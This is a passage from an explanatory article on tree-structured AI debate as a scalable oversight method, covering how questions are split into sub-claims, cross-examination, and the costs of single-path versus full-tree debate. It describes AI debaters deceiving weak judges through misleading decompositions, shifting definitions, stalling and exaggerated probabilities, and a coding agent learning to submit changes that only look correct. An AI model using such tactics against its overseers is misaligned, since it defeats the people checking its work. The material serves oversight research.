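# Debating a question as a tree of sub-claims: hierarchical decomposition for scalable oversight

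## Background: AI debate and the reason for splitting a question

AI debate is a method for scalable oversight, where people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to check in full. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In a flat debate, the two sides argue over the whole question in a single transcript, and the judge gives a single verdict. In a tree debate, they split the question into sub-claims, and split those further, until the pieces are small enough for the judge to rule on directly.

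### The oversight problem

Suppose an AI coding agent submits a six-thousand-line change across eighty files and reports that it makes a billing system faster without changing what any customer pays. The engineer who has to approve it has one afternoon. She can run the tests, but the agent wrote some of them. She can read ten files closely, but if there is a fault, it may lie in how a file she hasn't read uses code from one she has. In practice, she will approve the change if it looks right. If the agent's developer then uses approvals like hers as the reward in training, the agent will get better at producing changes that look right, and some of those will be wrong.

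*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Sometimes people can wait and judge an answer by its consequences instead, since customers eventually notice a wrong bill, but for many tasks the wait is too long. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy as an example. Several years of growth figures might show whether the advice was good, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

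### Flat debate and consultancy

Debate gives the agent an opponent, usually a second copy of the same model. A flat debate over the billing change would run like this:

1. Both debaters see the question, which is whether the change is safe to merge.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
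5. When developers use debate for training, the winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, so the two have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Irving and colleagues wanted a game in which nobody has to defend a falsehood, so both debaters may open with the same answer. But experimenters often assign one debater a wrong answer, as Barnes and colleagues did, to test whether the judge can catch it. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

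The 2018 paper gives the example of a debate over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which appeals to the judge. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because good debaters stick to the one line of dispute that decides the answer. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because she would in effect have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

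The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. There is reason to hope it does in the billing case, where an honest critic (the debater whose task is to find flaws in a claim) needs to produce only one customer whose bill comes out wrong. But a single debate proves little. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a win counts as evidence only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms. Long training against an equally strong opponent is meant to ensure that the losing side raises them. Because human verdicts are expensive, a model that imitates the judges can supply most of them.

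In the 2018 paper's only experiment, a small one, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else of the image. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The gain was large, but the judge was a program and the agents could not misreport a pixel's value.

An articulate expert can help a judge even without an opponent, so experimenters need a baseline for debate. They usually use consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions, but nobody argues against the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the same position as this judge. It also summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024, with both human and model judges, in which judges were less accurate under consultancy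 than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Where the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

More recent results also favor debate for human judges, but less strongly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it, while accuracy in the consultancy group changed little, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The final figures are hard to compare because the two groups started ten points apart, and 57.61% is too low for a decision such as approving billing software. When weaker language models were the judges, the results ranged from significant gains to losses.

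### Why splitting appeals

A flat debate still requires the judge to follow an argument about the whole question, which gets harder as the debaters' skill increasingly exceeds the judge's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. In all four games, the success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

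In early debates run by Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater could usually steer away from the flaw in their argument, although in theory an honest debater wins by focusing on that flaw. The debaters understood a set of tricky physics problems and the judges did not. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The debaters took turns writing free text, with no other structure, and the dishonest one ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and kept returning to the most compelling part of their case. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably tell who was right.

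To address this, the team made the narrowing compulsory. Each side breaks its case into a few sub-claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed sub-claim. The verdict on the last round decides the whole debate.

The engineer cannot assess the claim at the root of the tree, "no customer's bill changes". But once the debaters have reduced their disagreement to a leaf, such as "the new rounding function returns the same result as the old one for an amount of 10.005", she may well be able to assess that. This assumes that the sub-claims together settle the claim above them, which is a demanding condition.

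Three proposals from 2018 share this idea of giving the human a small part of a large task. In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues describe the full justification for an answer as a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show anyone. A single path through this tree, chosen by strong opponents, is evidence about the rest, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game between them.

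In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person splits a question into subquestions, passes them to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to predict the answer this team would give. The improved model makes the team more capable, so the cycle can repeat.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people split up the evaluation of a task but not the task itself. For example, to score a novel written by one agent, a person relies on other agents to summarise the plot, check the spelling and trace how the characters develop. The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the novel, because the writing agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

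Debate grew out of attempts to understand amplification, and the two methods are closely related. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. In a debate, the debaters defend their own sub-claims, and an opponent who is trying to win chooses which ones to challenge. This helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to guess the right one. For example, an amplification tree needs several levels to find the best of a thousand holiday destinations, whereas a debater can answer a proposed destination by naming a better one.

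### The factored cognition hypothesis

The proposals share an assumption, usually called the factored cognition hypothesis, that a hard answer can be supported by many small steps, each of which a person can check. The name comes from the research organisation Ought. *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question in a field of physics they have never heard of. They will almost certainly fail. But suppose they could delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with its own fifteen minutes. If each copy could do the same, there would be up to ten thousand tasks at the second level. The hypothesis is that enough levels would produce the answer, although no single worker would see the whole problem.

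Nobody has shown that splitting works for the questions people care about. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and their models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. Their case for optimism is an analogy with companies and other organisations, which often outperform any individual in them.

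*AGISF Week 4* (2023), a summary of a course on AI safety, is more doubtful. Some tasks consist of steps that have to follow one another, so extra workers don't help much. Chess looks easy to divide up, but in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs coordinated by strong players. This is weaker evidence against tree debate than it seems, because the team had to find good moves, while a judge only has to check claims that someone else has found. The summary's author thinks splitting would remain useful for verification even if the general hypothesis were false.

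The objection Barnes raised in her interview with Filan is harder to set aside. Some of what a model knows is a rule of thumb that worked on all its training data. Similarly, a veteran engineer may distrust a piece of code because similar code has failed before. She may be right, but no short chain of steps supports her judgment, and checking it would require going back through the old cases. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* defends debate without relying on the hypothesis, but tree debate seems to need it because its purpose is to split questions.

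### What a judge could settle in principle

If a question does split cleanly, a weak judge can in theory go a very long way. Irving and colleagues show this by replacing the human with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can decide only fairly easy problems. If an adviser can hand it a piece of evidence *x* to check, it can also decide problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, the class NP. Add an opponent who may reply with *y*, and Alice wins if

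∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that debate can decide are those in the class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the running time grows exponentially. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that its state at any moment has a short description. By the 2018 theorem, every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem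 can be written as a formula of this alternating kind, and a debate is that formula played as a game.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can still decide a debate. In a small example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater must then say how many lie in each part of the range, and claims five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four. The dishonest debater next claims that two of the five lie between 5 and 10, and the judge can check those few numbers and find only 7. The same procedure works for the primes below a trillion. If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false. Bob says which half, and after about forty halvings a single number remains for the judge to test. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no winning reply.

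However, Alice must know the correct count for every range that might come up, and Bob must know which half is wrong each time. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited computing power and play optimally before a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still described it as unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

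The prime-counting game is a single-path debate. At every split, the debaters follow one disputed sub-claim and drop the others until they reach a leaf, and the verdict on that leaf decides the root. In a full-tree debate, they contest every leaf, which requires much more judging. A rule then combines the verdicts level by level into a verdict on the root.

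## How a question is split into sub-claims

A tree debate depends on splitting the question well. This is easy in the prime-counting game, because the number of primes up to 20 is the number up to 10 plus the number from 11 to 20, and anyone can see that the two ranges cover everything. Most questions are harder to split. Someone has to propose the sub-claims, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to propose the wrong ones.

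### What makes a split valid

In a valid split, correct answers to the sub-claims settle the parent claim, and the judge can see that they do. For example, a cardiologist may know that the level of a certain blood protein settles whether a treatment works, but if the judge can't tell that the two are connected in this way, a verdict about the protein doesn't help her.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, build both requirements into the combination rule. Their rule is a simple algorithm M that the judge and both debaters agree on before the debate begins. It takes the parent claim x, the list of sub-claims y, and a list z with an answer to each sub-claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. M may reject the split, in which case it returns no verdict whatever the answers are. If it accepts the split, it always returns 1 or 0, and

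M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i,

where L gives the true answer to a claim. In other words, correct answers below must produce the correct answer above.

M may reject a split that is correct but hard to verify. The debater who proposed it then loses immediately, so a sensible debater offers only splits that the judge will recognise as sound. As a result, honest debaters can't use some good arguments. Li and colleagues think the rule is still useful as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid splits.

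The definition guarantees a correct verdict from M only when all the answers are correct, but that is enough to expose a false claim. Alice, who defends the parent claim, loses immediately unless M combines her answers into the verdict she claimed. If that verdict is false, at least one of her answers must be false, because M would have returned the opposite verdict if they were all true. Bob, the critic, therefore has a false answer to find. As in the prime-counting game, the same holds when Alice splits that false sub-claim in turn.

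An invented medical example shows what this looks like for an empirical question. Alice claims that drug D reduces deaths in heart failure, and she splits the claim like this:

- **Root:** Drug D reduces deaths in heart failure. (All three sub-claims must hold.)
  - **Sub-claim 1:** The trials counted deaths.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** The trials allocated patients at random.
  - **Sub-claim 3:** Most of the nine trials found fewer deaths among patients on D. (Most of the nine leaves must hold.)
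    - **Leaves 1 to 9:** Trial 1 found fewer deaths among patients on D, and so on up to trial 9.

The rule M takes the claims as input as well as the answers, so a single rule can require all the sub-claims to hold at the root but only five of the nine leaves further down. Li and colleagues use a similar example, in which the judge accepts a statistical assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it.

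Whether Alice's split is valid depends on what the judge has agreed to count as enough evidence. A statistician would probably ask for more, because one large trial can outweigh five small ones and someone may have run a tenth trial and never published it. In arithmetic, a debater can prove that the parts add up to the whole, but for most practical questions M records a standard of evidence that people chose, and the debate can't be more reliable than that standard.

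### True sub-claims that mislead

In the OpenAI debates of 2019, the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. Barnes and colleagues found that this was hard to counter, particularly when the honest debater only attacked the other side's case instead of presenting their own.

Suppose that D does not reduce deaths, and that Alice supports her claim that it does with two different sub-claims: D makes irregular heartbeats rarer, and patients with irregular heartbeats die more often. If the rules make Bob dispute one of them, he loses either way, because both are true. His objection is that D may kill patients in some other way, and he can't raise it by disputing either sub-claim.

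The 2019 rules let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to its parts. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had made this a question in every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer to the parent question is better? They call the dispute over it a meta-debate. Bob can now concede both of Alice's sub-claims and argue, on this question, that fewer irregular heartbeats don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. The debate then continues with the sub-claims of his objection.

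This works only if the judge can follow an argument about whether the sub-claims imply the answer, which may be the hardest part of the original question. She probably can in the drug case. In a dispute over whether a list of lemmas implies a theorem, the debate about the implication might need as large a tree as the debate about the lemmas.

The team also tried to remove the advantage of framing the question first. Both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, each with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and then both raised objections to the other's argument. The team later asked which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true, because many claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. For example, if eight of the nine trials used a random number generator and one assigned patients by the day of the week, it is unclear whether "the trials allocated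 patients at random" is true, but "eight of the nine did" is plainly a better answer than "yes".

### Shifting definitions

A split can also fail because a word changes its meaning between branches. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if the critic disputes the first count, and 5 and 7 if the critic disputes the second. She can defend each sub-claim separately, but only by counting 5 twice.

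In general, the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two readings. On one reading X is true but does not imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. For example, X could be "the trials counted deaths". The trials may have counted only deaths from heart failure, while the root claim is about deaths from any cause. Alice then says she meant deaths from heart failure if Bob disputes the sub-claim, and all deaths if he disputes the implication.

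Splitting makes ambiguity worse, because a small piece of an argument lacks the context that would fix its meaning. One of the physics questions in the OpenAI experiments was about an iceberg containing an air bubble. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill over. The honest debater sometimes explained this in the few characters available, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably.

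Their remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the experimenters save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which branch the debate has followed since. In the prime-counting debate, the critic asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The copy has three options:

1. It answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The only prime in that range is 7, so the second sub-claim is false.
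2. It answers that the range includes 5. The two ranges now overlap, so the critic attacks the step from the sub-claims to the total.
3. It answers differently on different occasions, and the critic shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning takes place outside the main transcript, so the judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote. Under the 2019 rules, questions and answers could be up to 200 characters long, and a debater could ask the same question roughly ten times and quote the most useful answer.

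Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory. Consider a computation that runs for exponentially many steps, where each intermediate state is too long to write in the transcript. Alice gives a false final state and a vague description of the halfway state. The only halfway state that follows from the true start differs in at least one bit from the only one that leads to her false end, so Bob asks for that bit and learns which half to dispute. After another round or two, however, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague as well. Alice can then interpret the state between them to suit whichever half Bob attacks, and he can't isolate the error with a manageable number of questions. If Bob can question a copy of Alice from the start of the debate, her answers are fixed as if she had written out every state in advance. Barnes and colleagues show that this extends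 the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long.

The theoretical argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, which is plausible when both are copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not measure its effect. Because human debaters can't be copied, they suggested having a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answer in the debater's place. They also worried about training. They suspected that the game has no stable solution, because a dishonest debater would want to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with its own copies.

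### Gaps, overlaps and splits that go too far

Alice might leave out a sub-claim that the root depends on. Without sub-claim 2, her remaining sub-claims could all be true just because doctors gave D to the healthier patients. Bob can again respond in the debate over the implication, by naming the missing condition and explaining how the root could be false without it. This is harder than examining a false sub-claim that Alice has written down, because Bob has to think of the missing condition himself.

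Sub-claims may also depend on one another. Suppose Alice says that 20 patients on D and 50 on the placebo died in trial 4. Bob knows from the hospital register that there were 60 deaths in all, so one of her figures must be wrong, but he can't tell which. If he gives each a 50% chance of being right and the judge multiplies the two, she will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are right, when there is none. Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters answer each question assuming that its author's earlier answers are true. Bob would give the first figure 50% and the second, assuming the first is right, 0%. The product is then 0%, as it should be, but the debate over one sub-claim can't be entirely separate from the debates over the others.

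Splitting a claim too finely can make some errors harder to find. Alice could divide "trial 4 found fewer deaths" into two thousand leaves, one for each patient. The judge could easily check whether patient 1,127 was alive on a certain date, but she couldn't tell from any single record that someone had moved the sickest patients into the placebo group. She would need to compare records, which the split has put in separate leaves. The 2019 rules partly addressed this problem by giving the judge the transcripts of all the earlier rounds on the path to the last one and asking her to use them for context.

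Splitting a question finely can also require more precision than a judge has. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of the honest argument for two physics answers. The trees had about thirty claims even with less than half of each expanded. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim's probability was about 100% or 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

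### Who does the splitting

The judge, the defender of the answer or both debaters could propose how to split a question into sub-claims. In iterated amplification, a person splits the question. Li and colleagues have Alice do this, and the OpenAI rules had each debater split their own side of the case.

In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer a given question directly or split it into sub-questions and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, a suitable tree exists for every question with a correct answer, and a person can check each leaf and each step up the tree, even if they couldn't find the tree themselves. Amplification needs the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one, provided that the debaters are capable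 enough to find the tree.

That is a good reason to let the debaters split the question. The judge in the drug case may never have heard of random allocation, but she can understand why it matters once a debater proposes it as a sub-claim. The drawback is that Alice wants to win, so she will choose the split that suits her. An agreed combination rule and a debate over the implication are meant to limit how much she gains by this.

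Shah argued that under the weak version an honest first player always wins a debate of unlimited length. She states the sub-claims and their answers, and her opponent has to dispute one of them or concede. Each dispute brings them one level closer to a leaf that the judge will decide in her favour. Demski objected that the opponent might dispute none of them and argue for a different answer instead. Suppose the honest player derives 2 + 2 = 4 from 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Her opponent answers that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. The opponent then defends 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Each claim follows from the next, and the tree never reaches a leaf.

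So the rules have to make a critic answer the other side's sub-claims. If they don't, Shah suggested, the debaters could explore both sides' trees in parallel, which would double the work. Barnes and Christiano had a similar problem with dishonest debaters who kept returning to the same question, so they made debaters give up a small part of their score for every further round. The debate ended if neither side was willing to do so. Real debates also have a length limit, so a tree must be shallow as well as finite. Shah thought that some questions presumably have no tree within a fixed depth.

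### Knowledge that does not come in steps

All of this assumes that an honest answer has a justification that can be split into sub-claims. Barnes and Christiano doubt that much of what experts know is like this. They distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. They say experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step. An expert's argument is short because it relies on concepts the layperson lacks.

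A cardiologist might distrust trial 4 because its placebo patients died faster than the patients she has treated, much as the veteran engineer distrusted a piece of code. If the rules require sub-claims, she will have to construct an argument that doesn't reflect how she reached her view. Barnes and Christiano noticed that even honest debaters sometimes had to do this. They concluded that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to verify through debate, and that people would also need ways to trust what a model has learned from data.

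The objection doesn't apply to everything people learn from observation. People can split the claim that D works without knowing why it works, because the evidence is nine trials whose records a judge can inspect. The difficulty arises when the evidence remains only as a trained intuition in a person or model.

The OpenAI physics debates can't show how serious the difficulty is, because Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose questions that their debaters could answer by understanding the problem. They ran into trouble with a question about slinkies. Videos clearly showed what happens, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work in such cases.

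Ought tested a related assumption, that people can evaluate an argument one step at a time with little context. Its researchers wrote short structured arguments for claims about film reviews, with quotations from the reviews as evidence. Ought (2020) reported that without splitting, evaluators did no better than chance at telling true root claims from false ones. With one or two levels of splitting, they did better across a range of settings, and when the root claim was false, the two-level trees were more likely to contain a step that looked implausible. However, participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The evidence for a claim about a review is also in the review itself, so the experiment provides little information about the cardiologist's case.

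*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to avoid the objection. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation a person can understand of why the argument is bad, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. An answer then stands until someone defeats it, and doesn't need a tree of supporting reasons. In his example, one AI advises a person who has found $100 to buy a kitten. A second AI objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten.

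Shah replied that this restores the tree structure, because each answer becomes a parent claim, supported by the claims that B is the best objection to it and that C defeats B. But the judge can't check that B is the best objection, and Demski pointed out that the weak hypothesis requires leaves she can verify. He also argued that some true answers have no supporting argument. For example, if Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, no debate will establish it. Shah answered that an AI should then say that nobody can know. He eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions don't imply even the weak hypothesis.

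Demski's proposal can't distinguish honesty from dishonesty if a clever enough opponent can find a convincing objection to every argument, including the good ones. Shah made this criticism, and Demski agreed that it applies to sufficiently capable players. He still hoped that honest objections would be easier to find during training.

Even if that hope is justified, it helps flat debate more than tree debate. In a flat debate, the cardiologist can say she distrusts trial 4, and the remark can stand until someone gives a good reason to dismiss it. In a tree debate, she would have to enter the remark as a leaf, and the judge could check it only against her word.

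## Debating every branch or following only one

Once Alice has split a claim into a tree, she and Bob can either contest every leaf or follow one line of dispute down to a leaf. This choice determines how much the judge has to read and how much the debate depends on Bob knowing where the fault is.

In the billing example, Alice claims that no customer's bill changes, and splits this into sub-claims about prices, taxes and discounts. She splits each of these by billing period (monthly, quarterly or annual), and then by currency (dollars, euros or yen). The tree has width 3 and depth 3, and all 27 leaves must hold. Suppose 26 of them are true, but the new code rounds annual discounts differently in yen, so the leaf "discounts for annual customers who pay in yen are unchanged" is false.

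### The two procedures

A full-tree debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers the root claim, splits it all the way down, and marks each sub-claim true or false. The record now holds the whole tree.
2. Alice and Bob open a thread for each leaf. Alice defends her answer there and Bob criticises it, and each thread has its own transcript.
3. The judge reads one thread at a time. She sees the leaf and the arguments about it, and records a verdict. Several judges can share the work.
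4. A program applies the combination rule to the leaf verdicts, then to the verdicts one level up, and so on to the root.
5. The program returns the verdict on the root along with all the verdicts below it.

In a single-path debate, most of the tree never appears:

1. Alice answers the root claim, and the record holds only that answer.
2. Alice splits the claim and answers each sub-claim.
3. Bob picks one answer that he disputes. The record shows his choice. The debaters set the other sub-claims aside, and nobody rules on them.
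4. Alice splits the disputed sub-claim, Bob picks again, and they continue until they reach a leaf.
5. Both argue about the leaf. The judge reads these arguments, with the earlier rounds on the path as context, and records one verdict.
6. If the judge upholds Alice's answer to the leaf, Alice wins the debate over the root. Otherwise Bob wins.

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues used more symmetrical rules, in which both debaters presented a case and both could object. A debater who received an objection could either challenge it or concede it, which made it part of their own argument. The next round covered one of the challenged objections. The debate ended when it reached the depth limit or when no challenged objection remained.

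The judge in these debates was told to assume that exactly one debater was honest and to accept anything both of them agreed on. She could then look for evidence that one side had lied instead of weighing two whole cases. The assumption fails if both debaters lie, but Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't change which strategy is best, provided that honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They had not fully worked out how the assumption would affect model training.

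### What each procedure costs

A tree of width q and depth d has q^d leaves. On a single path, Alice makes d splits and answers q sub-claims at each, so she gives qd answers below the root. The judge rules on one leaf. The table assumes ten minutes per verdict, the limit that Barnes and colleagues set for their judges.

| Tree | Procedure | Sub-claims Alice answers | Leaf verdicts | Judging time |
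|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 3, d = 3 | Full-tree | 39 | 27 | 4.5 hours |
| q = 3, d = 3 | Single-path | 9 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| q = 10, d = 4 | Full-tree | 11,110 | 10,000 | about 1,670 hours |
| q = 10, d = 4 | Single-path | 40 | 1 | 10 minutes |

The engineer could just about finish the smaller full tree in her afternoon, but the larger one would take her most of a working year. Adding another level would multiply the number of leaves by ten, but it would add only ten answers to a single path.

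A model trained to imitate the judge could give most of the verdicts in a full-tree debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their entire arguments and let the model look for flaws. The elaborate rules of single-path debate are for arguments too large to check in full.

### Why one leaf can be enough

As in the prime-counting game, a false answer has at least one false answer below it, so Bob will lead the judge to a false leaf if he recognises a false answer at every level. In the billing case, he picks discounts, then annual customers, then yen, and the judge compares one old invoice with one new one.

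So the judge does not need to check the other 26 leaves, because Bob wants to win and would have challenged one of them if it were easier to refute. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they cover many branches, so a debate that follows only one can be short. Debaters can also turn a long chain of steps into a shallow tree by repeatedly halving it, as they do with the primes. A chain of a million steps then needs about twenty rounds.

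For an example outside software, suppose an inventor offers an investor a box that he says will produce electricity forever, and a physicist says it can't. The judge is the investor, who knows little physics. The physicist gives three reasons: energy can change form but can't be created, electricity is a form of energy, and the box contains no unlimited source of energy. The inventor has to dispute one of these reasons or argue that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

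Suppose the inventor disputes the first claim. The physicist splits it into further claims, including that researchers have tested the principle many times and that the results overwhelmingly support it. The inventor replies that one well-known experiment contradicted the principle. They now disagree about the result of a particular experiment, which the investor can have someone repeat. She never has to decide whether electricity is a form of energy, because the inventor didn't dispute that.

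A cleverer inventor would accept every experiment but deny that the experiments establish a general law. Nobody can test every possible machine, so the physicist would have to defend the law with abstract concepts, which the investor may not understand. The path would then end with the investor judging how far the evidence generalises, which is much harder for her than reading a meter.

Irving and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in a proof thousands of pages long. A critic names the first faulty lemma, which commits him to accepting everything before it, so he can't switch to another lemma when he starts to lose. The dispute may end at an inference full of terms the judge doesn't know, but she can sometimes see from its form alone that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about relying on this kind of judgment, and said that only experiments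 could show whether people are good at it.

Irving and colleagues also worried about questions that require a judge to weigh several lines of evidence, since a debate that follows a single path ends at only one of them. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the evidence combines by something as simple as addition, but they were not sure it gives the right result in general.

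### When the critic picks the wrong branch

The case for single-path debate depends on Bob choosing a false sub-claim at every level. If he follows a true sub-claim even once, Alice can answer honestly from there on and win at the leaf. Suppose only one sub-claim is false at each split and Bob finds it 90% of the time. He then reaches the false leaf in 73% of debates at depth 3 and 66% at depth 4.

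If Bob knows that some bill has changed but not which one, he can only guess. His chance of reaching the false leaf is 1 in 27 in the billing tree and 1 in 10,000 in the larger one. Repeating the debate is inefficient because random paths often lead to leaves that the judge has already seen. Bob would need 80 random paths to have a 95% chance of reaching the false leaf in the billing tree, whereas a full-tree debate covers every leaf with 27 threads.

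Bob therefore doesn't need to know where to look in a full-tree debate. If the debate follows only one branch, he has to choose at the root between prices, taxes and discounts, each covering nine leaves. In the full-tree thread about annual discounts in yen, he only has to test one narrow claim, and running a single invoice through the old and new code may be enough. He still has to notice the error, and if he misses it, the judge may approve the leaf.

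The full record is also more useful to the engineer because it shows which of the 27 cases failed and would show a second fault if there were one. A single-path debate stops at one fault, and if Alice wins, the record contains no verdict on any other leaf.

Li and colleagues point out that finding the false sub-claim may take far more computation than writing the sub-claims did. The 2018 theorem avoids this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues instead have Bob draw branches at random with calculated probabilities. This helps when the root can be false only if many sub-claims are false, but not when one false sub-claim is enough, as in the billing tree.

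### Who chooses the branch

When Alice has answered every sub-claim, Bob can pick the answer he disputes. If she hasn't, who chooses the sub-claim to debate depends on how the sub-claims combine. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that works this way. When all the sub-claims must hold, Bob, the critic, chooses, because one false sub-claim refutes the main claim. When only one must hold, Alice, the defender, chooses. For example, if Alice claims that at least one of nine trials found fewer deaths, she has to name one that did, because a single trial that didn't wouldn't refute her claim.

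Who should choose the branch is less obvious when both debaters present a case, as they did at OpenAI. Barnes and colleagues left the question open in 2019 and let the dishonest debater choose in the meantime, so that their tests would err on the side of being too hard. Barnes and Christiano describe a later option, in which each debater proposes a branch and the experimenters pick one of the two at random. They then pick the honest debater's branch in about half the rounds, but over four rounds there is still a 1 in 16 chance that they never pick hers.

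If the choice is random, a dishonest debater can stall by returning to an old question whenever his proposal is selected. The charge for further rounds, which Barnes and Christiano call a recursion payment, discourages this. If only one debater is willing to pay, that debater chooses the branch. If both are, the experimenters randomly select one of them to choose.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each payment is 0.05 points. An honest debater who expects another round to raise her chance of winning from 60% to 90% gains 0.3 points on average, so she should make the payment. A dishonest debater who repeats an old question loses 0.05 points each time without improving his chances, and after twenty repetitions he has lost as much as the win is worth. However, if the payment is too high, honest debaters will stop before they reach a leaf, and if it is too low, it will do little to deter stalling.

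### Claims stated as probabilities

Honest debaters are often unsure, and a rule that rewards the better answer can penalize them for admitting it. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge gives the win to the number closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time, and training teaches models to exaggerate.

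The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which is a way of awarding points such that a debater expects the highest score by stating the probability they actually believe. Barnes and Christiano used a logarithmic rule. If the claim is true, the honest debater's lead is the logarithm of her probability divided by her opponent's. If it is false, it is the logarithm of the same ratio for the probabilities they gave to its being false:

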